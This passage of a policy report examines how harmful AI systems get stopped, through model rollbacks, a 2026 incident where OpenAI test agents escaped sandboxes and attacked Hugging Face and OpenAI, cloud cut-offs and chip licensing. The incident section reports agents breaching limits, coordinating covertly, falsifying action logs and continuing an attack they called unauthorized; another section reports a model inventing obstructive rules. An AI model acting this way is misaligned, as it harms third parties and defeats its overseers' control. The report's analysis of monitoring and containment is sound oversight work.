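| Decision | Sunday for the prompt, Monday for the rollback | Tuesday, exact time unpublished | Unpublished |
| Execution | About 24 hours for the rollback | Unpublished, but within the 16 hours | Last change reversed after four days |
| Total | About five days | About 16 hours | From four days to, at most, 47 days, depending on the change |

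Public complaints helped to reveal the fault in all three cases. Flattery and praise for Hitler are easy to recognise and to share in screenshots. A model that quietly helps someone plan an attack produces no such complaints, because the only person who sees the answer wanted it. Poor computer code is much less harmful than the faults in the other two cases, but the Claude Code case is a better guide to subtle faults that affect only some users.

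Users may also mistake a deliberate restriction for a fault. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with hidden limits on some questions about language-model research, to stop competitors from using the model to build rivals. Users complained that the model was obstructing their work, and the company withdrew the limits on 10 June, within two days of introducing them. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted it should have told users and promised visible notices instead.

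Complaints about long projects continued into November. By then Anthropic blamed the model's habit of inventing rules for itself during a long task and keeping them after they had stopped being useful. It had seen this in Fable 5 and in a later model, Opus 5.5, and could only promise a correction in future versions. It advised users to ask the model to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones. Anthropic could remove its hidden limits at once because it had added them to the product, but it has no sound version to return to when a habit persists from one model to the next.

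### When users want the model back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. After many requests from paying customers, it decided within 24 hours to bring the model back for them, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some had become attached to it. Telecinco's *OpenAI apaga ChatGPT 4-o, su modelo más polémico* (2026) cites accounts in Forbes of people who cried and felt they had lost a friend.

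Many of these users valued the quality that had caused the trouble in April. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style, and subscribers told OpenAI that they liked its warmth. The rollback had removed only the worst of the flattery. A harmful trait that users like is harder for a developer to remove than a fault that annoys everybody.

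OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o succeeded. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By then newer models let users choose a friendlier tone, and only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, though that could be several hundred thousand people if the figure applies to all of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI had spent six months building a substitute and gave users 15 days' notice, neither of which a government can offer when it orders an immediate withdrawal.

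The August removal was a commercial decision, so OpenAI lost little by reversing it. If officials had ordered it on safety grounds, they would have received the complaints and had to defend the order to people who felt the model had helped them. Users probably resist a removal more the longer they have had the model. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for about 15 months when OpenAI first removed it, while users had had the April update for a few days and Fable 5 for three. Users object even to planned retirements. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, some called the loss "painful", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026).

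### Preparing to lose a model

Businesses depend on models in a more practical way. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a government-ordered shutdown could disrupt work around the world, and says organisations must plan for one. He lists three bills introduced in Congress between July and September 2026, including an AI Emergency Button Act.

Existing arrangements mostly suit planned retirements. A customer can stay on a fixed version and move when the developer announces an end date. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers large customers some older models for a limited transition period. In an emergency, the developer must remember to end this access too, or its largest customers could keep the dangerous model longest.

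Preparing for a sudden loss takes more work. An organisation needs a fallback, as O'Brien and colleagues advise for safety-critical customers. It also needs to know which of its processes call which model, and to test the substitute on its own tasks. Claude Code's results declined after one added instruction about message length, so a business that switches to a different model overnight should expect some of its prompts to stop working properly. It is unclear how many organisations have made these preparations, but Patel's question suggests that at least some customers start planning only after a retirement is under way.

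### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback changes only a model's later answers. Grok's posts stayed on X after the bot had stopped, and on the evening of 8 July xAI was still working to remove them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). Any screenshots remain after a post is deleted. Programmers who used Claude Code in March may still have its poorer code in their products.

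ChatGPT's private conversations are harder to deal with, because only the user and OpenAI have a record of them. VentureBeat reported in 2025 that the model supported "outright delusions and destructive ideas" while the April update was live. The rollback did not help people who had already acted on such answers, and they may not have known that the model was faulty. OpenAI could search its stored conversations for dangerous advice and warn the people who received it, as a carmaker writes to owners about a defect, but this would mean reading very private exchanges. OpenAI promised to improve its tests, give more weight to its testers' doubts and announce updates more clearly. Its account does not mention any attempt to contact people who had received harmful advice.

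## The Hugging Face attack: stopping a developer's own agents

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took nine days to find out that the agents were its own. In the last section's cases, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic knew that the faulty products were theirs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal test, so no customers depended on them and OpenAI didn't need permission to stop them.

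### The attack of 11 to 13 July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to exploit the flaw to retrieve hidden text called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking requests in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do.

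Some of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, got past the controls on internet access, and left messages for each other on an internal server that supplied their software packages. Of the tasks the agents discussed there, 93 per cent were among these 198.

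The figures for the scale of the attack come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public. The investigators analysed records from OpenAI, relying heavily on AI agents, and warn that they may have missed some of the errors those agents made.

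Hugging Face thinks the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents had already found a way to generate correct flags, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

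According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They ran their own commands there at 16:07, and within another 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 of the company's machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They might have done much more damage. A Hugging Face employee quoted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) said that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result, which nobody had required them to do.

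### What Hugging Face stopped

Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials, all without knowing who was attacking. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". That means Monday 13 July at the earliest, nearly two days after the first theft. Weekend cover had probably been a weakness, because the attack spread over a weekend and the company has since improved its alerting so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

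According to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, Hugging Face's defences had earlier blocked numerous attempts over several days, but nobody reacted. Kaspersky sells security products and so has an interest in this lesson, but staff commonly make the mistake of treating a blocked attempt as a success and looking no further.

Hugging Face found the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts through security alerts. To work out what the attacker had done, it used language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried hosted commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The providers' safety filters blocked much of the work, because a log full of attack commands looks the same whether an attacker or an investigator submits it. Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from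 the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. It says the analysis then took hours instead of days.

The company advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack. A developer could also approve known security teams in advance, much as Anthropic approved about 100 organisations for Mythos 5. Without either measure, safeguards on hosted models can slow the people trying to contain an incident.

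It is uncertain whether Hugging Face's measures ended the attack. The company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. But Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents had stopped early on 12 July, when their test runs ended. The investigators do not know why so many runs ended together. Hugging Face may have shut out the remaining attackers when their numbers were already falling.

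Hugging Face's measures did not affect the agents, which were running on OpenAI's computers. From 13 to 19 July, the agents attacked OpenAI's own research network.

### How OpenAI found its own agents

OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July it contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attacker had taken any OpenAI data. Neither company realised at the time that OpenAI had caused the attack.

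At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity in its research systems. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, took full control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account.

OpenAI had no reason to think of Hugging Face until 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that the name of OpenAI's package server had turned up in its own investigation. Willison (2026) reconstructs this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, using a talk that OpenAI gave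 at a security conference.

OpenAI therefore identified its agents through a request for help with something else. Hugging Face had an important clue, the server's name, but it is unclear when it found the name or whether anyone there recognised it. In its announcement on 16 July, Hugging Face said only that it did not know which model had powered the attack.

Stopping the agents took longer than stopping one set of test runs. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and closed 311 storage areas they had used for messages. OpenAI also blocked all runs of ExploitGym and cut most of the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down everything that used models from the research model's family, and it locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model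 and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version.

A developer could hardly have better conditions for shutting off its own agents. OpenAI controlled the machines and had no users to consult, yet it needed nine days after the discovery to finish stopping them. A laboratory keeps many versions of a model, and different teams may be running them for different purposes. Shutting down only the model responsible would not have been enough, because on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found access material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights.

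### Which steps were slow

The Hugging Face attack partly resembles the imagined invoice fraud, in which switching off the agent was the quickest step. OpenAI's alert came 199 hours after the first theft on 11 July, and the first test run was halted about six hours later.

OpenAI halted the runs because the agents were attacking its own systems, before it knew of any link to Hugging Face. Attribution could still have saved time. If Hugging Face had recognised the name of OpenAI's server by 16 July, a phone call to OpenAI might have stopped the agents three days sooner.

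The delay in stopping the agents also harmed Hugging Face less than you would expect from the 205 hours. Its own time to contain was about 58 hours, from the first theft to the last action in its timeline. Hugging Face had been free of the agents for six days when OpenAI halted the runs. Most of the damage that an earlier halt would have prevented after 13 July was to OpenAI.

The evidence from before the attack changes the picture more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI's own reports supply the details:

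- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to communicate. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package server. The next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it.

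After the third warning, OpenAI took the server offline, repaired the flaw, replaced the server and revoked credentials. It allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. The agents regained internet access by another route on 8 July and reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

By 27 June OpenAI had detected the behaviour and knew which of its tests was responsible, but it made the wrong decision about how to respond. A responder looking at one odd test run could reasonably have taken it for a technical nuisance, and OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. The people who had seen the board in May had not told those who could have stopped the tests.

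Stopping the run in June might not have prevented the later attack. OpenAI's investigation found that the research model had picked up the habit of probing its surroundings during training, and the July agents got out through a flaw that the repair had not addressed. But a longer suspension, until someone understood why the agents were communicating, would have given OpenAI a much better chance of preventing the attack. The company has since said that it should have responded sooner to some early signs.

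The incident therefore supports the claim that shutting a system down is seldom the slowest part of stopping it, although OpenAI's shutdown was slow to reach every copy. Before the harm, people who had the relevant information made a decision that missed a chance to act, so the incident does not show that detection and attribution are always the obstacle.

### A pause unless staff find a false alarm

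OpenAI has changed its procedure to make mistakes in that decision less likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that automated monitors now read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, along with its actions. They look for behaviour such as deception, data theft or attempts to get round security. OpenAI already used such monitors on much of its other work, but not on the tests involved in the attack. It now requires them for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

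When a monitor flags something, the system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the page, they pause the activity. The run on 27 June continued because nobody thought it dangerous enough to stop, but under the new rule somebody would have to show that it was safe to continue.

If that alert had counted as severe, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33 on 19 July, about two hours before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets. But the tool had reported only unusual account activity, which might not have met the threshold. How OpenAI defines a severe alert therefore matters as much as the half-hour deadline.

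Agents can also do a lot in 30 minutes. On 11 July, a message gave the other agents working credentials just 26 minutes after the first theft from Hugging Face's production systems. If the notification and the staff check each take the full half-hour, an agent has an hour to act. OpenAI is working on ending a test automatically when nobody answers the page, and says it eventually wants to shut down severe cases without needing a human. It is also building tools to find and halt every test of a given type across the company.

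Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed its estimate that these monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and the company's planned remedies were outside the scope of their work. The monitors were adjusted using this attack, so they should be good at detecting it, and the estimate is weak evidence of how they would handle a new one.

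The July agents were unusually easy to monitor in one respect, because they wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned that attacking a third party was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. The agents also tried to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found successfully falsified records of the agents' actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though the falsifications were all small and easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of these attempts affected the logs its monitors read. A model that left its intentions out of its reasoning would be harder to catch, and the July records don't show whether the monitors could do it.

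An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. OpenAI's security staff received one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue. If the new procedure works, it will probably be more because of the pause rule than the earlier warning.

### Telling the victims and the authorities

No published account shows a government agency stopping any part of the attack. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Forlini cites a Reuters report that the company told the FBI, but the date is unknown and the FBI declined to comment. OpenAI's technical report credits its lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood with helping the response, and mentions no government agency. Officials seem only to have received a report, although the incident later prompted bills in Congress.

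Reports to an agency might have helped with attribution. From 5 July OpenAI had evidence that its own agents had taken over its package server, and at some point Hugging Face found that server's name in its own evidence. An agency that had received both reports could have connected them before 20 July, if Hugging Face had found the name by then. The two companies were investigating separately and did not have each other's evidence, and a victim may hesitate to accuse a well-known firm based only on a server name.

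OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and announced its responsibility on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). It was slower to notify others. The agents had also used accounts on other companies' services, and on 28 July OpenAI was still saying that it would notify the owners.

OpenAI took far longer to report another case, in which its AI gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered the access in August, but the Australian government learned of it only on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after the discovery.

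| Event | Harm starts | Detection | Notice and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take control of OpenAI's package server | 26 June | 5 July, by OpenAI (9 days) | Software's maker on 6 July (10 days), public account on 5 August (40 days) |
| Attack on Hugging Face, from the victim's side | 11 July | 13 July or later (at least 2 days) | Law enforcement and the public by 16 July (5 days) |
| Attack on Hugging Face, from OpenAI's side | 11 July | Alert on 19 July (8 days), link to Hugging Face on 20 July (9 days) | Hugging Face on 20 July (9 days), public on 21 July (10 days) |
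| Access to the Medicare portal | 18 June | August (44 to 74 days) | Australian government on 10 September (84 days) |

The table counts from the start of the harm, but in the two attacks whose dates are known to the day, OpenAI told the party most directly concerned within a day of understanding what had happened. It had practical reasons to do so, because it needed Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and the maker of the package server to repair the software. Hugging Face had also already gone public, so OpenAI's connection to the attack was likely to come out. None of these reasons applied to the Medicare portal, where OpenAI was the only party that knew.

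An organisation that does not know about an intrusion cannot change its passwords, check its records or warn the people whose data it holds. In the Medicare case the Australian government could do none of these things for 84 days. Better monitoring at OpenAI would have shortened the first part of that delay, but the rest depended on someone deciding to tell the government.

OpenAI's plan of 26 August covers that decision only in general terms. In it, OpenAI promises to decide who is responsible for notifying affected parties "where appropriate". The plan gives staff 30 minutes to justify letting a suspicious agent continue, but sets no deadline for telling a victim or a government.

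## Cutting off a cloud customer: Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because it ran them on computers it controlled. Other harmful systems will run on machines that a customer rents from a cloud provider. The provider can switch the machines off, but it may know little about what they are doing. In September 2025 Microsoft chose on its own to cut off cloud services to part of the Israeli military.

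The case concerned a surveillance archive that used AI services, and no model had malfunctioned. A provider hosting a harmful AI system would have the same difficulty finding out what the customer is doing and acting before the customer can move elsewhere.

### What Microsoft knew

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency. From 2022, it stored intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to an investigation by The Guardian and two Israeli outlets. The Guardian's follow-up report, carried by the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, said the archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) adds that the unit reportedly used Azure to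 transcribe and translate intercepted material, and that intelligence sources said the calls had helped to prepare airstrikes.

In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) reported that it had reviewed its work for the Israeli military, interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, and had found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken the company's terms of service. The Guardian published its investigation on 6 August. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, run by the law firm Covington & Burling, and on 25 September it told staff that it had disabled some of the unit's services.

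The second review covered Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, but not the customer's files, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), a memo from the company's president. The records contained information on how much Dutch storage the ministry used and on its use of AI services, but could not show what was in the recordings. Smith claimed only that the evidence supported "elements" of the newspaper's reporting. Covington's final findings, which Microsoft published in June 2026, were the same.

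Microsoft cut off a customer for a use it had inferred from its own records and press reports. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information the company could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. The size of the archive was weak evidence by itself, because an army has many lawful reasons to store thousands of terabytes.

Some of the missing knowledge may have been inside the company. The Guardian reported that Microsoft and Unit 8200 had planned together to move intelligence material to Azure. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that headquarters later investigated a claim that its Israeli managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The head of the Israeli office left in May 2026. At OpenAI, too, the people who had seen the warning signs could not have stopped the tests.

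Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* describes several changes that address this weakness. The company is reviewing how it manages employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments, and staff can now report suspected misuse anonymously. Both changes could reveal a harmful use without anyone reading a customer's data.

### Fifty days to act, a few days to leave

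The archive had existed for about three years when The Guardian described it, and Microsoft announced the cut-off 50 days later. Sources told the newspaper that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of publication, which would mean the storage was already empty when Microsoft disabled it.

Microsoft disabled only particular subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had followed the rules. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and the ministry kept its Windows and Office licences.

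Accounts of the effect conflict. According to Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, Israeli military officials said that the unit had backed up the data beforehand and that the military's operations had suffered no damage. *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security*, an opinion article from the Israel Democracy Institute, claimed that the decision had already affected signals intelligence. The officials had a reason to play down the loss, and the article's writer, who was urging Israel to reduce such vulnerabilities, had a reason to stress it.

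Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions, so the transfer is unconfirmed, but the move would have been easy. An earlier investigation carried by Responsible Statecraft found that the army already kept some intelligence from Gaza on Amazon's servers. By May 2026, according to estimates reported by Globes, Israeli defence units had moved a significant part of their cloud work to Amazon and Google.

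Amazon and Google may be unable to do what Microsoft did. They hold Israel's main government cloud contract, called Nimbus. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* reports, from finance ministry documents obtained by The Guardian, that the contract forbids them to restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaks their terms of service. The digital rights group EFF argued that Microsoft's action left the two companies no excuse for doing nothing. They have the technical means to cut off a customer, but a provider that has signed such a clause risks a breach of contract if it does so.

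Cutting off the unit ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance, but the surveillance probably continued. To stop such a system, a government would have had to reach every likely supplier at the same time, before the story appeared in a newspaper.

### What a provider can see and do when the customer runs AI

How much a provider knows depends on what it sells. When a customer rents bare machines and installs its own software, the provider knows the account holder's name and payment details, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and how much data goes where. It can often guess the type of work from these facts. Training a large model uses thousands of chips for weeks, with constant data exchange between them, while a chatbot handles many short requests, and their number varies with the time of day. The pattern would look much the same for a chatbot used for fraud as for one used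 in ordinary sales.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the large cloud companies also sell access to finished models through their own APIs. The provider's software then handles every prompt, so the provider could filter requests or search them for misuse. Microsoft sold the Israeli ministry a translation service of this type, but the company still relied on business records because it had promised not to examine customers' content. Some newer processors can keep data encrypted while they work on it, which stops even the provider's engineers from reading it.

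Cloud providers cannot see what their customers do on other systems. Microsoft said in its May statement that it could not see software running on a customer's own servers or the Israeli ministry's operations on other companies' clouds.

A provider can suspend the customer's account, which stops everything the customer runs there, including any harmless services. It can reduce the number of chips a service runs on, which slows the service and works well against abuse that depends on volume, such as mass fraud. It can also block network traffic, which cuts the system off from its users and targets but leaves the machines on, so investigators can still examine what is in memory. This is often the best first step against an agent, as long as the provider can find every machine the agent uses.

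### How concentrated AI computing is

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone held roughly a quarter, equivalent to about five million of Nvidia's H100 chips, the unit Epoch uses to compare different processors.

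All five companies are American, so the US government could in principle reach most of the world's AI computing through them. Other governments would mostly be asking foreign companies to act, although they have some power over data centres on their own soil.

Meta owns chips but has no cloud business, so its chips are a chokepoint only for its own systems. The table combines the two Epoch AI explorers with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) to show who could switch off the leading developers. The estimates are uncertain, with a range of about 1.0 to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind.

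| Developer | Computing in use, December 2025 (millions of H100 equivalents) | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | Mostly its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | Mostly its own data centres |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so their suppliers could stop them. No outside supplier could stop Google DeepMind, so a government would have to deal with Google itself. The same is largely true of Meta and SpaceXAI.

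The whole cloud market, of which AI services make up about a third, is less concentrated by revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 Amazon had 26 per cent of revenue, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Their combined share was 61 per cent, down from the 63 per cent that Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026) gave for the first quarter.

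### Who falls outside the large clouds

Concentration matters most for systems that need a great deal of computing. A criminal group running an open-weight model for invoice fraud may need only a few chips, which it can rent from dozens of firms. Specialist chip-rental firms, known as neoclouds, had 5 per cent of the cloud market in early 2026 but a much larger share of its AI business. By the second quarter, nine of them were among the 40 largest cloud providers, according to ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026). A small firm may have no security team working at night, and it loses more by refusing a customer than Amazon would.

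An American or European order can reach a foreign cloud provider only if the provider operates in the territory the order covers. Alibaba had 4 per cent of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, the same share as Oracle, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). Epoch AI expects that most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China, and notes that these companies can also rent computing abroad. Its estimates leave out smuggled chips.

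Customers with several providers are harder to stop than you might expect from the ownership figures. If one of OpenAI's providers suspended its account, OpenAI could move its most important work to the others, and ChatGPT might slow down but stay online. Officials would need all the providers to act together, and each would want to know that its competitors were also suspending service.

Cloud providers also rent capacity from each other. Microsoft rents some from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, and SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. The firm that operates the machines may know only that its customer is Microsoft, while Microsoft knows who is using them. An investigator who starts from a machine's network address may have to go through two or three companies to identify the user, which lengthens the attribution stage.

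### Making providers identify their customers

The US government has tried to close part of this gap. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and to report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The proposal was based on two presidential orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and one from 2023 on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which weakened the basis for the reporting duty. The 2021 order, from his first term, remained in effect. At the end of 2025, nearly two years after proposing the rule, the department had not finalized it.

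Congress has focused on a related problem. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent the same chips in another country without importing anything. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control such access as it controls exports. The House passed one version in September 2024, which lapsed, and another in January 2026, which then needed Senate approval. The bill concerns who may use the chips, so it would give officials a reason to cut off a prohibited customer but would not help them notice harmful use by a permitted one.

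Customer identification would have made no difference in the Israeli case, because Microsoft knew who its customer was. It would help more with the invoice fraud, where tracing the account took 26 hours, although a criminal can still use a front company or a stolen account. A rule for foreign customers would also require a provider to check everybody to find out who is foreign, a problem Anthropic met in June 2026. Limiting the checks to customers who rent large numbers of chips would make them much cheaper, because those customers are few and usually sign contracts, but it would exempt small cases like the invoice fraud.

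### Chips that need a licence to run

The operating licence that the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024 would put the control in the chip. In a typical design, a protected part of the chip checks for a digitally signed permit that expires after a fixed period. If the issuer refuses to renew the permit, the chip slows down or stops.

The main advantage of a licence is that it could reach machines that no cloud provider controls, including those in a developer's own data centre, at a small rental firm or with a buyer abroad. Officials would not need the operator's cooperation. In an emergency, though, a chip would keep running until its licence expired. If licences last 90 days and an order arrives at a random moment, that would take 45 days on average. Shorter licences would stop a dangerous system sooner, but they would also make every data centre dependent on a renewal service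 that must never fail.

The mechanism is not ready for use, because existing versions still need hardening against tampering. An owner has physical possession of the chip and years to attack it, so it is harder to protect than a server in a guarded building. According to Axios, the think tank also says that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate so that every advanced chip included the mechanism. If Epoch AI is right that Google's five million H100 equivalents are a quarter of the total, about 20 million are already in use worldwide, and a requirement for new chips would not affect them.

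Withholding processor licences from a data centre would stop its processors whatever they were running, so a hospital's software would stop along with a fraudster's. Licensing is therefore much better suited to stopping a dangerous system that fills a whole facility than to stopping a misused account.

### Privacy, customer trust and abuse

Cloud providers won't notice harmful AI unless somebody looks for it, but their customers include hospitals, banks and newspapers with good reasons to keep their data private. Microsoft chose not to look at the ministry's files, which left it less certain, but its review still found enough to justify a limited cut-off. Providers could extend this approach to AI by watching for unusual patterns of chip use and asking the customer to explain them. This works best with established customers, because a company with a reputation to protect would probably answer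 honestly, while a criminal would lie.

Trust is harder to protect, because the customers who most fear being cut off can negotiate contracts that prevent it. Israel already had this fear in 2021, when it obtained the Nimbus terms, four years before Microsoft acted. Berger expects security agencies to avoid private providers, especially foreign ones, if cut-offs become common. Microsoft's own losses were moderate. Globes reported that the ministry wanted to renew its contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale.

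The risk of abuse is the most serious of the three objections, because a provider could also cut off a harmless customer. Microsoft acted under pressure from employees and investors, and other employees or investors could press a provider to drop a newspaper or an opposition party. Berger asks where a company should draw the line, and whether a company that objects to surveillance in its cloud should also worry about a government's use of Word or Windows. He recommends that companies publish clear policies on what customers may do, and suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in such decisions.

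Giving the government a say in these decisions would create a different risk. An official can informally ask a provider to drop a customer, and the provider can cite its terms of service, leaving the customer with no government order to challenge in court. Maldonado wants written notice and a right to appeal for orders against developers. The same protections for cloud customers would reduce this risk, and hearing appeals after the suspension would avoid delaying action in an emergency. Microsoft announced its decision publicly and heard the ministry's side, but it judged the case itself, and the evidence it relied on remains private.

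## Disrupting a criminal AI service: Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In July 2024 Microsoft could see that someone was using its AI services to make sexual images of celebrities. It could not tell who from the accounts, which belonged to businesses that were not involved. In the Israeli case, by contrast, Microsoft knew who its customer was but could not see what the customer stored.

Microsoft blamed a group it calls Storm-2139, which had stolen the businesses' credentials and was selling access. Over seven months, the company replaced the stolen keys, got a court's permission to seize a website and named four of the people it held responsible. Other criminals sell AI that doesn't depend on a stolen key, so stopping them takes different methods.

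### The stolen keys

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group abused the Azure OpenAI Service, which includes the image generator DALL·E. Anyone who sends a customer's API key looks like that customer to the service.

Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024. The victims included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft does not know how the group obtained every key, but thieves often search published code for keys programmers left in it by mistake. The group used up credit the customers had paid for and generated thousands of harmful images.

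Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides Storm-2139's members into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted it and sold access to it; and users, who made the images. Providers often sold several levels of service at different prices.

Closing the accounts would have cut off the victims along with the thieves. Replacing a stolen key shuts out the thief, and the customer can keep using the service after installing the new one. Steven Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which brought the case, writes in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the company revoked the group's access when it discovered the activity.

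The complaint, however, dates the fraud from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024, which is 53 days. Both accounts could be right if the group switched to other stolen keys as Microsoft replaced the first ones. The complaint says the misuse would have continued after September if Microsoft had not replaced the credentials. It also says the group would probably resume if it got more, so replacing keys is quick but contains the group only temporarily.

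Microsoft was also able to protect only its own customers. The complaint alleges that one defendant had adapted the software for Google's cloud, using what appear to be stolen Google keys, and that two others had versions for several companies' AI services. The group could keep selling access to those companies' models unless the companies also replaced their customers' keys.

### The lawsuit and the seized website

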